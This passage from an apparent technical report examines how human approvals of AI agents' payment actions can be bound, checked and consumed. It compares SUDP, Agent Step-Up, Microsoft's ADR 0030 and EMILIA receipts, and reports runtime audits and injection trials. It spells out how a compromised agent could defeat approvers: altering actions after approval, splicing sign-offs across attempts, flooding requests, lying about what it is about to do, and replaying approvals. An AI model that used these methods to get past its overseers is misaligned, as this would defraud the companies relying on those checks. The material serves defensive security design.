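SUDP differs most from Agent Step-Up in how it stores the secret. Agent Step-Up relies on a trusted gateway to hold its credentials. The SUDP custodian keeps the secret encrypted and can't decrypt it alone, because the key comes from the approver's passkey, in the same gesture that signs the operation, so someone who copies the custodian's files gets nothing usable. The key has to reach the custodian without any intermediary being able to read it. The secret is also exposed in the custodian's memory while the payment runs, and Yu and colleagues rely on specialised hardware to protect it there.

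One SUDP signature can also cover an ordered list of operations, so a controller could approve thirty invoices with one gesture. The signature covers every line, so if the agent swapped the amounts for Alder and Birch, the signature check would fail. The EU's batch rule, as worded, doesn't guarantee that such a swap would be caught. The approver has to see the whole list on one screen, which each company that adopts SUDP has to build.

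The other design belongs to Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a collection of open-source controls for agents. Microsoft (2026) announced the toolkit in April with approval workflows that can require several approvers, and a sample policy from Microsoft requires two approvals within 30 minutes. The toolkit's developers document major design choices, with their context and consequences, in architecture decision records (ADRs). In Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, "accepted" means the developers have implemented the decision.

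ADR 0030, accepted on 11 June 2026, covers approvals for exact actions. Kodathala and colleagues write that the toolkit hashes the canonical action, consumes the approval at execution, and refuses to act if a check fails. A language model's output can't count as a human approval. But the approver doesn't sign the digest, so an outsider has to trust the toolkit's own log.

| | Agent Step-Up | SUDP | ADR 0030 |
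|---|---|---|---|
| Approver signs the digest | yes | yes | no |
| Who builds the approval screen | the gateway | each adopter | the host application |
| Uses per approval | one, or several under a grant | one, a set number, or unlimited until expiry | one |
| Security proofs | machine-checked | written by hand | none |

Kodathala and colleagues ran attacks against ADR 0030's implementation and rated it the strongest outside design they tested. Every attempt to change the action after approval failed. They found two weaknesses. First, the toolkit writes decimal numbers in Python's format instead of the standard canonical one, so three of five sample numbers would produce a different digest in a program written in another language. The mismatch would block a valid approval but wouldn't let a bad one through, and writing amounts of money as text avoids it. Second, the toolkit allowed 50 pending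 requests at once, because ADR 0030 leaves that limit to the host application.

They also tested AP2, which rejected every attempt to change what the user had signed. AP2 enforced its spending budget only if the company using it kept the running total itself. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, did worse. Its form for asking the user a question displays whatever text the tool's server sends. Two different payments produced identical requests, and both went through after the user accepted. The MCP specification already includes an instruction to use a separate web page for sensitive requests.

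### Approvals in ten agent runtimes

A developer who adds an approval step usually relies on the *runtime*, the software that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes. They ran tests on nine and reviewed the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One of the nine, smolagents, has no approval mechanism, while CrewAI and AutoGen each have two. Not every test applied to every mechanism, so the totals below differ:

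| Question | Mechanisms measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the approved action stay fixed until it runs? | 8 | 3 yes, 1 partly, 4 no |
| Does an approval work only once? | 7 | 2 yes, 5 partly |
| Does anything limit repeated requests within a run? | 7 | 0 yes |

The OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval of code and the MCP software kept the approved action fixed. LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and CrewAI's approval of tool calls did not, although the CrewAI problem was minor. In Google's ADK, only someone with write access to the stored session could change the action.

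The five "partly" results on single use all occur because the runtime keeps the approval in the run's saved state. If a program restores an earlier copy of that state, the approval is unused again and the action can run twice. Someone who restores a backup after a crash could accidentally pay Alder a second time. A separate record of used approvals that doesn't roll back with the run would prevent this.

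An earlier disclosure reported that Agno allowed changes after approval in versions up to 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues found the same problem in 3.1.3, the newest version they tested, although that version fixed one form of repeated execution.

None of the runtimes appeared to produce an approval record that an outsider could verify, though this judgment comes from reading their programming interfaces, not from testing them. Nearly all the runtimes also leave the developer to write the approval screen. A careful developer can close several of these gaps, so the audit describes the runtimes' defaults, not every product built on them. It doesn't cover Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor. Kodathala and colleagues wrote manual test procedures for those three but didn't run them.

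### What the Tamarin prover checks

Passing tests doesn't rule out a broken approval. Tamarin is a program that searches a mathematical model of a security protocol for attacks. The researcher writes the protocol as rules that use up some facts and produce others, much like the linear logic described earlier. For example, one rule uses up the fact "this approval is unused" and produces an execution.

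The model assumes that the cryptography works, so nobody can forge a signature or find two inputs with the same hash. In the Agent Step-Up model, the attacker is the agent, which chooses every call, sees every signature and all the gateway's replies, and can send any message at any time. The researcher states a *lemma*, a claim about everything that can happen under the rules. Tamarin tries either to prove the lemma for any number of sessions or to find a sequence of events that violates it.

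Kodathala and colleagues checked 53 lemmas, and all had the result they expected. That doesn't mean Tamarin proved 53 security properties, because some of the lemmas describe deliberately weakened designs and were supposed to fail. For the Alder payment, the main proofs establish that:

- if the payment runs, the controller approved that payment beforehand
- each approval leads to at most one execution
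- if an auditor accepts the receipt, the controller's passkey signed that digest.

Some of the proofs depend on up to three hypotheses:

1. The controller decides from the trusted part of the card, not from the agent's explanation.
2. Only the holder of the device can register the controller's first passkey.
3. The approval page shows the card that matches the challenge it sends to the passkey.

Removing any one of them let Tamarin find an attack. Single use depends on none of the three. The auditor's check depends only on the second, which limits what a receipt can prove. If the controller believed a false explanation, or the page showed the wrong card, the receipt would still prove that the controller's passkey signed the payment to ALDER-02, but not that the controller knew the money was going there.

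The weakened designs also show what each part contributes. When Kodathala and colleagues removed consumption from the model, only the single-use lemma failed. When they replaced the passkey with a secret key shared between approver and gateway, only non-repudiation failed, because either party could have produced the record.

The model leaves out the free text that a grant allows to vary. It also can't rule out programming errors in the gateway's 5,600 lines of Python.

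### Tests with simulated approvers

Kodathala and colleagues measured what each part of the design adds by running several approval designs in the same gateway, each lacking particular properties. A program controlled the attacking agent, and simulated approvers replaced people. One simulated approver compared the whole card with the user's task and never missed a difference, so it did better than any person would. Another read only the main fields and missed differences at assumed rates.

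Over 27,108 scripted trials, binding the approval to the exact tool call made the clearest difference. Four of the attacks take place after the approval. Each had a success rate of 1.00 when the approval covered only the session, and 0.00 against Agent Step-Up with the approver that reads the main fields. The simulated attacker used one technique per scenario, so an attacker who adapts might do better.

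Binding doesn't help if the controller approves the wrong action in the first place. The second set of trials therefore used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that pairs a user's task with a harmful instruction planted in the material an agent reads. In 609 such pairs, the agent gave a false description of what it was about to do:

| Simulated approver | Agent's description only | Trusted card with agent's explanation | Trusted card alone |
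|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the action shown with the task | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Believes any text from the agent | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

Each number is the share of attacks that succeeded. The remaining 0.03 came from actions that the policy allowed without human approval. For an approver who believes the agent, the trusted card helped only when the agent's explanation was removed, which is a good reason to leave the explanation out.

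The trials also give a rough idea of how well EU-style approval screens work. When the screen showed only the payee and the amount, 20% of the attacks got past the approver that reads the main fields, compared with 6% when it showed the full card. In that comparison, the agent described its actions honestly and the gateway still bound every argument, so the difference came from what the screen left out.

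### Language models as approvers

Some agent products already ask a language model to approve actions instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine vendors on 23 attacks and 11 harmless but slightly unusual-looking requests. Each model saw every request as the agent described it, then as a trusted card with and without the agent's explanation.

The 15 models caught 30% of the attacks from the agent's description and 98% from the trusted card, and every model did better with the card. The lowest catch rate with the card was 90%, compared with a highest rate of 52% with the description alone. Unlike the simulated approver that believes the agent, these models weren't misled by the agent's explanation when they also saw the trusted fields, and removing the explanation changed almost none of their decisions.

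The card also led the models to refuse some harmless requests. They refused none when given only the description, but 16% when given the card. When preparing the test, Kodathala and colleagues had put placeholder text where a real message would go, and the card displayed it. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the model cited the placeholder as the reason. Without those cases, the refusal rate would be about 2%.

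The catch rate depends much less on the placeholders. Even if every refused attack in which a model mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss, the card's catch rate would still be 0.92. The sample of harmless requests is small, so a company should test with its own invoices before relying on the 2% figure.

### Second devices and repeated requests

Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit from using a phone. They compared Agent Step-Up with a version that showed the same trusted card on the agent's own computer, with no second device or signature. The two versions produced matching results in 137 of 140 scripted-trial comparisons and in every AgentDojo comparison. The three exceptions arose because only Agent Step-Up offered grants.

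In those three cases, grants cut the attack rate from 0.20 to 0.00 for the simulated approver that reads the main fields. They raised it from 0.30 to 0.70 for one that sometimes approves without reading, because one careless approval also covered later calls.

The experiments were unlikely to show a benefit from the phone, since the simulated attacker never took control of the computer's display. If an attacker did, the approver couldn't rely on a card shown there, but a card on the phone could still be correct. The phone's passkey also provides the signature an auditor needs. A company that trusts the agent's computer and doesn't need outside proof could reasonably do without the phone.

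Repeated requests are a more serious problem. Agent Step-Up shows one pending card per session, merges identical requests, accepts up to six calls a minute and locks the agent out after three refusals. Flooding the simulated approver with requests succeeded every time without these limits and 45% to 60% of the time with them, depending on the settings. These estimates are rough because each setting had only 20 trials, and the 95% confidence interval for the default limits runs from 39% to 78%. The limits reduce the number of requests that reach the approver, but the approver can still mistakenly approve any that do.

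Asking for approval less often also has drawbacks. In a simulation where each request made the next approval more likely, 35% of attacks succeeded when the gateway asked about every action and 62% when it asked about none. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, 31% succeeded, mostly through actions it no longer asked about. The ranking of these policies changed with the assumptions about fatigue.

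None of the experiments involved people. The simulated approvers' error rates are assumptions, and the language models' results apply only to automated approval. It is still unknown how often a controller with thirty invoices to approve would notice the wrong account on a card. Kodathala and colleagues name a study with real users as the next step.

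## EMILIA receipts: binding several sign-offs to one attempt

Agent Step-Up takes one signature per approval, so sign-offs can't get mixed up. Schrock's *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* covers actions that need approval from several people, such as the Alder payment, and adds an attempt identifier to the data each approver signs.

The draft describes the EMILIA Protocol, and its only author, Schrock, works for EMILIA Protocol, Inc. Schrock submitted it to the IETF as an individual, and it isn't an adopted standard. The "Standards Track" label on its first page shows only the status the author intends for it. Version 12 is dated 16 August 2026 and expires on 17 February 2027.

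The defence against splicing is very new. The abstract of version 9, from 3 August, does not list an attempt identifier among the signed fields. Version 11, from 9 August, defines a format for presenting approvals before execution and requires the identifier in every context in that format. Version 12 keeps the format and mainly adds rules about stolen keys. Receipts in the older format remain valid without the identifier, so a company that wants the protection must require the new format.

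### What each approver signs

The agent's proposal is an *action object*, a JSON description of the payment that also lists the agent, the policy and the time of the request. The action digest is the SHA-256 hash of the object's canonical form. An account number can appear as a salted hash, which mixes in extra data to make the number harder to guess, as long as the payment service can recompute the hash.

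An approval service then prepares a separate *authorization context* for each approver. The controller's context in attempt 1 might look like this, with shortened values:

```json
{
  "ep_version": "1.0",
  "context_type": "ep.signoff.v1",
  "action_hash": "sha256:3b1f...",
  "policy_id": "supplier-payments@v4",
  "policy_hash": "sha256:c90e...",
  "initiator": "accounts-agent",
  "authorization_instance": "random-value-A",
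  "audience": "https://payments.example",
  "approver": "controller",
  "approver_index": 1,
  "required_approvals": 2,
  "nonce": "random-value-1",
  "issued_at": "2026-10-05T09:00:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-08T09:00:00Z"
}
```

The controller signs a hash of the whole context, so changing any field invalidates the signature. These fields do most of the work:

| Field | What it contains | What could go wrong without it |
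|---|---|---|
| `action_hash` | the action digest | the sign-off could support a different payment |
| `policy_hash` | a digest of the exact policy version | a sign-off given under an old policy could count under a new one |
| `audience` | the address of the service that will check the approval | another payment service could accept it |
| `approver` | the approver's identifier | one person's answer could fill another person's place |
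| `nonce` | a random value, different for each approver | a repeated sign-off would be harder to recognise |
| `expires_at` | the end of the sign-off's life | a forgotten sign-off could stay usable |
| `authorization_instance` | a random value, the same for every approver in the attempt | the agent could splice two attempts |

The last field is the attempt identifier, which each context needs in addition to its own nonce.

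Optional fields can record a digest of what the approver's screen displayed and the agent's reason for asking. The agent picks the reason from a fixed list, such as the size of the payment or doubt about its own judgement, and may add up to 280 characters of text. A compromised agent could tell the controller that compliance had already checked the new owner, and tell the compliance officer that the controller had. Schrock therefore requires the reason to be identical in every approver's context. A program written before that rule will still accept signatures given for different reasons, because each one is valid by itself. The agent's reason must never lower the number of approvals a payment needs.

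Both people can sign the same context fields without having read the same supporting file. The ownership document isn't part of the payment, so neither digest covers it unless the company adds the document's digest to the action object. The company would still need the attempt identifier, because a new attempt can use the same file.

### Who issues the attempt identifier

A random value protects the company only if the right component chooses it. Schrock assigns this to the service that will rely on the approvals, an authorization server, or another component that the service trusts for this purpose. This component, the issuer, must generate at least 128 random bits for each attempt and keep a lasting record of the value. Neither the approval service nor the *presenter*, which is whoever hands over the collected approvals, may choose it. In the Alder case, the payment service issues the identifier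 and the agent is the presenter.

Suppose the agent could choose the value. In attempt 1, the controller signs a context containing value A. In attempt 2, the agent reuses A, and the compliance officer signs a context that also contains A. The two sign-offs match, although the controller has never seen the ownership document.

If the payment service issues the identifiers, it will have registered a different value, B, for attempt 2, so it rejects A when it checks the signed value against its record. The agent might then claim that both sign-offs belong to attempt 1, where A is the correct value. But the compliance officer refused in attempt 1, and a refusal permanently ends an attempt. The approver also signs the refusal, so nobody can pass it off as a missing answer without discarding evidence.

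### The check before payment

In attempt 2, suppose the controller reads the new document and signs, as the compliance officer has already done. The agent collects everything into an *authorization bundle*. It contains the full action object, its digest, both contexts, both sign-offs, evidence about the approvers' keys and any evidence of what their screens showed. The payment service then works through eleven steps:

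1. It checks that the bundle has exactly the required fields and contains no ambiguous JSON, such as the same field name twice.
2. It recomputes the action digest from the full description.
3. It recomputes the hash of each context and checks that all the contexts contain this action digest and share one policy digest, one audience and one attempt identifier.
4. It compares the attempt identifier with the value registered for this attempt.
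5. It verifies each signature with the approver's key from a trusted directory.
6. It compares the approvers in the bundle with the list that its policy requires. It also checks that the agent isn't among them, that nobody counts twice and that enough people signed.
7. It checks by its own clock that every context is still valid.
8. It compares the audience with its own address.
9. It checks any current information that the policy calls for, such as whether the company has revoked a key.
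10. If the contexts refer to a permission from another system, it verifies that permission separately and checks that it covers the same action.
11. It evaluates its current policy again and compares the policy's digest with the one the approvers signed.

Attempt 2 passes. Both contexts contain the payment to ALDER-01, the current policy and value B.

Step 10 would let a company tie the two sign-offs to an OAuth transaction challenge or an AP2 mandate. Schrock provides a field for this but doesn't define the link for either system, so the company would need a separate specification.

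Step 11 prevents an old approval from being used after the policy changes. If the company decides on Tuesday that payments to new owners need a third signature, two sign-offs from Monday no longer suffice. But the digest covers the complete policy, so even correcting a spelling mistake would change it and force everyone with a pending approval to sign again. Keeping supplier payments in a separate policy would limit the disruption.

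### The spliced set

Suppose the controller hasn't answered in attempt 2. The agent takes the controller's sign-off from attempt 1 and bundles it with the compliance officer's from attempt 2. The action digests match because the agent reused the old action object, including its request time.

| | Controller's sign-off, attempt 1 | Compliance officer's sign-off, attempt 2 | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
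| Action digest | 3b1f | 3b1f | yes |
| Policy digest | c90e | c90e | yes |
| Audience | payments.example | payments.example | yes |
| Approver | controller | compliance officer | yes, both required |
| Nonce | 1 | 2 | yes, they must differ |
| Signature | valid | valid | yes |
| Expiry | 8 October | 9 October | yes, if today is 7 October |
| Attempt identifier | A | B | no |

The payment service refuses the bundle at step 3 because the contexts don't share an identifier. If the agent replaces A with B in the controller's context, the hash of that context changes and the controller's signature fails at step 5. The agent can't write B anywhere else either. The bundle has its own identifier, but no approver signs it and Schrock forbids using it as a substitute.

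The controller can fix this by signing again. That is little extra work for a payment of 48,000 euros, and it is useful here because the controller may object to Alder's new owner. But when a new attempt follows a trivial problem, such as a failed connection, the same rule means approvers must sign again with nothing new to consider. The services should therefore keep the same attempt open through technical faults and create a new identifier only for a new round of decisions.

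### Two approvals out of three

A company that worries about holidays might let any two of its controller, compliance officer and treasurer approve a payment. This is an *m-of-n* policy, with m = 2 and n = 3. Suppose the controller and the treasurer sign and the compliance officer is away. A valid bundle contains three contexts and two sign-offs:

| Approver | Context in the bundle | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|
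| Controller | yes | yes |
| Compliance officer | yes | none |
| Treasurer | yes | yes |

One signature can be missing, but the bundle must still include all three contexts so that the service can confirm it lists exactly the people the policy names. A programmer could easily write a check that expects a signature for every context, which would accidentally turn a two-of-three policy into three-of-three. Every implementation must therefore pass a test with exactly two signatures and one unsigned context.

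The list of people has to come from the policy, not the presenter. Otherwise the agent could prepare contexts for two junior clerks with genuine keys in the company's directory, who might approve Alder's invoice because it looks routine. Their signatures would be valid and come from different people, and both would cover the right action in the same attempt. Step 6 rejects the bundle because the policy names neither clerk. The agent also can't lower the required number of signatures by writing "1" in the contexts, because the service applies the threshold from its own policy.

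An unsigned context could also hide a refusal. If the compliance officer refused, the agent could leave the refusal out, and the bundle would look the same as if the officer were on holiday. None of the eleven steps explicitly searches for refusals. The rule that a refused attempt can never be approved works only if the component that registers attempt identifiers also records refusals against them.

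Schrock's draft treats a refusal as final and makes no exception for m-of-n policies. A companion document, *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026), repeats that rule but also has the service weigh a refusal as adverse evidence, which suggests some discretion. A company with a two-of-three policy should decide in advance whether one refusal stops a payment that the other two people have approved, so that the choice isn't left to its programmers.

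### Satisfied, refuse or indeterminate

The check has three possible results. *Satisfied* means that the bundle meets the required standard of evidence, but it doesn't require the service to pay. The service still has to make its own decision and consume the approvals, which the bundle can't do by design.

*Refuse* means that something is definitely wrong, as with the spliced set, an expired context or a signature from the wrong clerk. *Indeterminate* means that the service couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the directory didn't respond or the record of registered attempts was unavailable.

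If the check had only two results, a directory that didn't respond would have to count as a pass or a failure. A pass would give an attacker a reason to knock the directory offline, while a failure could make the controller and compliance officer sign again for a payment that had nothing wrong with it. A third result, indeterminate, lets the service hold the payment and finish the check when the directory is back online. Schrock requires implementations to test that a timeout leads to neither payment nor an automatic retry.

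The same caution applies when another program reads the result later. Many systems that log agents' actions have a field for human approval but don't define what may go in it. Schrock (2026), in *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records*, proposes common rules for eleven such formats and proposals. Under these rules, a note that "a human approved" doesn't count unless it points to a signed approval of the same action. The program reading the record must also report separately whether the signature is mathematically valid and whether the company trusts its source. Someone could create a validly signed approval with their own keys, but it would pass only the first test.

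A missing approval proves nothing about what people decided. If an auditor wants evidence that nobody approved a payment, someone has to sign a statement that they found no approval, listing which records they searched and when.

### Approver keys and the directory

All these checks depend on knowing which key belongs to the controller. Schrock divides keys into classes by who holds them:

| Class | Where the key is | What a signature shows |
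|---|---|---|
| A | in a phone or security key, used with a fingerprint or PIN | the holder of that device confirmed the approval |
| B | in software on the approver's side | someone with access to that software signed |
| C | with the company that runs the approval service | that company states that the person approved |

Class A is recommended and uses a passkey, with the hash of the context as the challenge. Class C describes older systems. New systems should avoid it because whoever runs the approval service could invent an approval.

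The *approver directory* lists each approver's identifier, public key, key class, roles and the dates when the key is valid. It is a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that allows a short proof that an entry is in the list. The bundle can include that proof for the controller's key, so the payment service doesn't have to download the directory. When the controller gets a new phone, the company adds a new entry and ends the old one.

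Whoever manages the directory can get around the signatures. If the vendor that runs the approval service also manages the directory, it can't forge the controller's signature, but it can add its own key under the controller's name and sign with that. Schrock therefore wants the organisation to sign the directory, preferably with a key kept in hardware. If the vendor has to run the directory, an administrator at the organisation or a group of existing approvers must also sign every new entry. A payment service that finds only the vendor's signature on the directory should treat all the approvals as class C, even if each came from a phone.

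An approver may also delegate. If the controller can approve up to 100,000 euros and gives a deputy authority up to 30,000, the deputy can't sign for Alder. If the controller's own limit were 20,000 euros, the deputy's would also be 20,000, even with a delegation for 30,000. The protocol's reference software doesn't yet enforce this limit or the rule about vendor-signed directories, so a company that adopts it today would have to add both checks.

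The changes in version 12 deal with stolen keys. Suppose a thief gets the controller's private key in November. An approval that the company accepted and independently recorded in October is still good evidence of what happened then. But the thief can sign a new approval and date it October, and an auditor who has only the document can't tell it from a genuine one. The auditor needs outside evidence, such as a log entry that others saw before the theft. Without it, an auditor who has to know whether the signature came before the theft must report an indeterminate result. Even a genuine October approval can't support a new payment by itself, because the service has to apply the policy and key status in force on the day of the payment.

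### Different names, different people

The check enforces separation of duties by comparing identifiers. The agent can't approve its own proposal, and the controller can't also sign as the compliance officer under the same identifier. Schrock's quorum document also specifies comparing the keys, which detects when one phone is registered under two names.

A person with two identifiers and two phones passes both tests. This could happen innocently if the controller covers for a treasurer who has left, receives the treasurer's account, and registers a second phone for it. Under the two-of-three policy, that person could then pay Alder without anyone else's approval. The service can't detect that the two approvers are the same person, because their identifiers and keys differ. Only whoever registers approvers can prevent this, by checking who each new entry belongs to and not just the job title.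 The quorum document also has a setting that lets one identifier fill several places if the keys differ. It is off by default and the receipts draft doesn't allow it, so a company has no good reason to turn it on.

Two real people can also commit fraud together, or someone can threaten them both, and every signature would still be genuine. Schrock claims only that the record would identify the keys and names involved. That helps after the money has gone, though the prospect of being identified may also discourage the controller and compliance officer from colluding.

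### Putting approvals in order

Some companies want compliance to approve first so that the controller can consider its decision. The quorum document calls this *ordered* mode. In *threshold* mode, any sufficient group may sign in any order. Under an ordered two-of-three policy, the first two people on the list must sign, so the third can't stand in for either of them.

In its plain form, ordered mode checks that the approvers appear in the right sequence and that the issue times in their contexts increase. Those times are only claims, so a dishonest approval service could write 9:00 in the compliance officer's context and 9:05 in the controller's, but still collect the controller's signature first.

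Earlier versions of the document included a hash of the compliance officer's context in the controller's context to prevent this. That failed because a context exists before anyone signs it, so the approval service could prepare both contexts, obtain the signatures in reverse order and present them in the required order.

Version 4, from 6 September 2026, corrects the mistake. The controller's context must now contain a hash of the compliance officer's completed sign-off, including the signature itself:

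```
link = SHA-256 of:
         the name of the chain format
         one zero byte
         the canonical form of the complete earlier sign-off
```

Nobody can feasibly calculate this value until the compliance officer has signed. If the officer signs the same context a second time and gets a different signature, the link changes and the controller has to sign again. Relabeling an old chain can't add this protection, because the data the controller signed lacks the required hash. Schrock says the new construction has no formal proof yet.

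The check before payment is still needed with the quorum document, because none of its ten conditions for a valid set of approvals compares attempt identifiers. In threshold mode with a three-day limit between approvals, the spliced Alder set would meet all ten. The default limit of fifteen minutes would catch the splice, but only because the two contexts are a day apart. The new chain would also stop it, since each later signature covers a specific earlier sign-off. A company that uses neither the default limit nor the chain has to run the attempt-identifier check, and running it in every case is safer.

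Even a perfect chain doesn't show that the controller read or understood the compliance officer's decision. Schrock recommends showing each approver the earlier decisions and recording when each person received, opened and approved the request. A controller who approves two seconds after opening the page probably hasn't read it, and the payment service may discount that sign-off. The approval service supplies these times, though, so they are only as trustworthy as the service itself.

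Asking more people can even make review worse, because each may assume that the others have looked carefully. Schrock advises using the protocol only for rare, high-risk actions, not as a general approval system, and would rely on spending limits and lists of approved payees for ordinary ones. The Alder payment qualifies while its ownership is in doubt, but next month's routine invoice probably doesn't.

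## EMILIA receipts: consuming the approval set at execution

The payment service can pay Alder, rerun the eleven-step check on the same bundle and get the same result, because paying doesn't change the bundle. Schrock's quorum document describes its own test for a valid set of approvals as a pure function, meaning that the result depends only on the policy, the action and the sign-offs. To pay only once, the service also needs a record that changes when it uses the approvals.

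### Six states, three of them final

Schrock's receipts draft organises that record as a *state machine*, a fixed list of states and of the moves allowed between them:

| State | For the Alder payment | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | nobody has answered | partially approved, denied, expired |
| Partially approved | one of the two people has signed | approved, denied, expired |
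| Approved | both have signed, but no money has moved | committed, expired |
| Committed | the payment service has consumed the approvals | none |
| Denied | someone refused | none |
| Expired | time ran out before the service consumed the approvals | none |

Attempt 1 became partially approved when the controller signed, then denied when the compliance officer refused. Attempt 2 becomes approved once the controller reads the ownership document and signs.

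An attempt cannot leave any of the last three states. If a denied attempt could reopen, the controller's old signature would count again and the agent could keep asking until the compliance officer gave in. If a committed attempt could go back to approved, the service could pay Alder again on the same signatures.

One sign-off doesn't authorise an action that needs two. The approval service checks each sign-off as it arrives, so it can immediately reject one that is for the wrong action or from the wrong person. The payment service must still repeat the full check before it pays, in case the approval service didn't check properly.

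The table has no transition from approved to denied, which matters when a policy doesn't need everyone's signature. Suppose any two of the controller, compliance officer and treasurer can approve. The controller and treasurer sign, so the attempt is approved, but the compliance officer refuses before the payment goes out. Schrock treats refusals as final but shows no way for a late refusal to stop an approved attempt. A company that wants late refusals to count has to add its own rule, for example by having the payment service check for refusals when it re-evaluates its policy.

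### One identifier for the whole set

When the service pays, it has to mark something as used. The obvious choice is each sign-off it relied on, but that can fail when more people sign than the policy requires. Suppose the company adds its finance director to the list and lets any two of the four people approve. All four sign in attempt 2, and the agent makes two bundles:

| | Controller | Compliance officer | Treasurer | Finance director |
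|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle 1 | signed | signed | signature left out | signature left out |
| Bundle 2 | signature left out | signature left out | signed | signed |

Each bundle contains two valid signatures from the same attempt, so both bundles pass the check. The service pays on bundle 1 and marks the controller's and compliance officer's signatures as used. Bundle 2 contains neither signature, so the service pays again. A test with three approvers would miss this mistake, because any two pairs chosen from three people have someone in common.

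Schrock avoids the problem by having the service consume the attempt identifier. All four people signed contexts containing that identifier, B, so once the service consumes B, none of their signatures can support another payment. That includes signatures the service never saw and any that arrive later.

The bundle's own digest wouldn't work as a substitute because it covers the bundle's identifier, which no approver signs. An agent could change that identifier and present the same signatures under a new digest.

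### Two workers with the same approvals

In outline, the payment service runs this:

```
if check(bundle) is not "satisfied": stop

B = attempt identifier in the bundle

changed = update attempts
            set   state = "committed"
            where id = B
            and   state = "approved"
            and   expiry is later than now

if changed = 0: stop    (used, expired or not approved)

pay Alder, with B as the idempotency key
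```

The service checks the bundle before consuming the approvals because otherwise an agent could use up two good approvals by sending a faulty bundle for attempt B. The update includes the expiry again because the approvals can expire during the check. Schrock also requires an auditor to confirm that the service consumed the approvals while they were valid, so a payment one second late would leave a receipt that fails the audit.

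The update has to be atomic. Suppose a retry after a network error sends the same bundle to two copies of the service, worker 1 and worker 2. If a programmer writes the reading and the marking as separate steps, this can happen:

| Time | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Recorded state of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | reads "approved" | | approved |
| 2 ms | | reads "approved" | approved |
| 5 ms | writes "committed" | | committed |
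| 6 ms | | writes "committed" | committed |
| 10 ms | pays 48,000 euros | | committed |
| 11 ms | | pays 48,000 euros | committed |

Worker 2's write causes no error because it replaces "committed" with the same value. The database looks correct, with one attempt marked as committed, and only the bank statement shows two payments.

The gap in this example lasts a few milliseconds. If the service reads the state and then spends a second looking up approvers' keys, the gap grows to a second and the mistake becomes much more likely.

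With the conditional update, both workers can still pass the check:

| Time | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Recorded state of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | update changes 1 record | | committed |
| 6 ms | | update changes 0 records, so it stops | committed |
| 10 ms | pays 48,000 euros | | committed |

Worker 2 must report a replay. Before starting a new attempt, the agent should ask what happened to attempt B, because worker 1 may have paid Alder or may have crashed after the update but before the payment.

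Some companies will put an authorization server in front of the payment service, as in the OAuth proposal. The server accepts the bundle and issues a *grant*, which here permits this one payment. Schrock requires the server to tie the bundle's digest, the attempt identifier and all the nonces to a single grant in one atomic step. Two simultaneous requests then can't produce two usable grants, although a retry may get the same grant back. The payment service must still consume the grant, because the agent could present it twice.

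### What an auditor can learn from a receipt

After the payment service consumes the approvals, the approval service assembles a *Trust Receipt*. It contains the action, the contexts, the signatures and a consumption record, which gives the identifier B, the state "committed" and the time. It also contains proof that the receipt is in a log, which is a Merkle tree like the approver directory. The receipt includes the log's signed summary, so an auditor who already has the trusted keys can check everything offline.

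The auditor recomputes the digests, checks the signatures and confirms that the identifier in the consumption record is the one the approvers signed. That last check prevents someone from attaching one attempt's approvals to another attempt's consumption record. "Committed" means only that the service consumed the approvals, not that Alder received the money.

The receipt also can't show that the same approvals weren't used elsewhere. Suppose the company runs its payment service in Dublin and Frankfurt under one web address, and the two databases copy changes to each other every few seconds. The agent sends the bundle to both at once. Each service finds that the audience field contains its own address and that B is approved in its own database. Dublin pays, then Frankfurt pays, and each payment gets a valid receipt. An auditor who has only the Dublin receipt can't tell that Frankfurt also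 paid.

Dublin and Frankfurt are separate *consumption domains*. A consumption domain is all the executors that mark approvals as used in the same atomic record. Schrock's single-use guarantee applies only within a domain. Two workers sharing a database belong to the same domain, however many bundles they receive.

One remedy is to register each attempt as open in only one location. If the company registers B in Dublin and doesn't copy it to Frankfurt as an open attempt, Frankfurt has no record to change and can't pay. Restoring a backup can also make used approvals valid again, as in some of the agent runtimes, so after a restore the company should close every attempt that the backup shows as open.

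The log's proof shows that the Dublin receipt is in the log, but not what other receipts are there. To find a duplicate, an auditor would have to search the whole log for a second use of B. A dishonest log operator could also show different versions to different people. Schrock recommends that independent witnesses sign the log's summaries, which makes conflicting versions easier to expose. However, comparing summaries doesn't prove that everyone received the latest one, and if an executor pays without producing a receipt, the log has no record of the payment.

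### Where the check happens

A correct check protects the payment only if the agent can't pay some other way. Schrock defines three classes of deployment:

| Class | What checks the approvals | Who can get around the check |
|---|---|---|
| Verified execution (strong) | the system that performs the action | whoever controls that system |
| Gated middleware (standard) | a program between the agent and the credential | an operator who can change that program |
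| Evidence only (basic) | nothing, before the action | anyone able to perform the action |

In the strong class, the payment system itself refuses to pay without valid approvals and consumes the permission in its own database. Someone who takes over the agent or the approval service still can't pay Alder.

In the middleware class, the payment system relies on a separate program to do the check. This works well against a confused agent or a prompt injection, but an administrator could switch off the check or send a payment instruction directly. Agent Step-Up's gateway probably falls into this class when it calls a payment service that doesn't check approvals itself. If Alder is paid and no valid receipt exists, that is evidence that someone bypassed the check, but the money has already gone by then.

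The evidence-only class produces records for an audit but stops nothing. It can still be useful while a company finds out which payments its policy would have blocked.

Schrock requires each receipt to state the class in the `enforcement_class` field and forbids companies from advertising a stronger class than they use. The reference software doesn't write that field yet, and the draft's sample receipt doesn't include it. For now, a buyer should ask which system checks the approvals and who else holds a credential for making payments.

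### What the formal models cover

Schrock requires every implementation to follow five rules:

- an attempt reaches a final state at most once
- a sign-off counts only for the action it covers
- no attempt leaves a final state
- nobody approves their own proposal
- no attempt becomes committed without passing through the earlier states.

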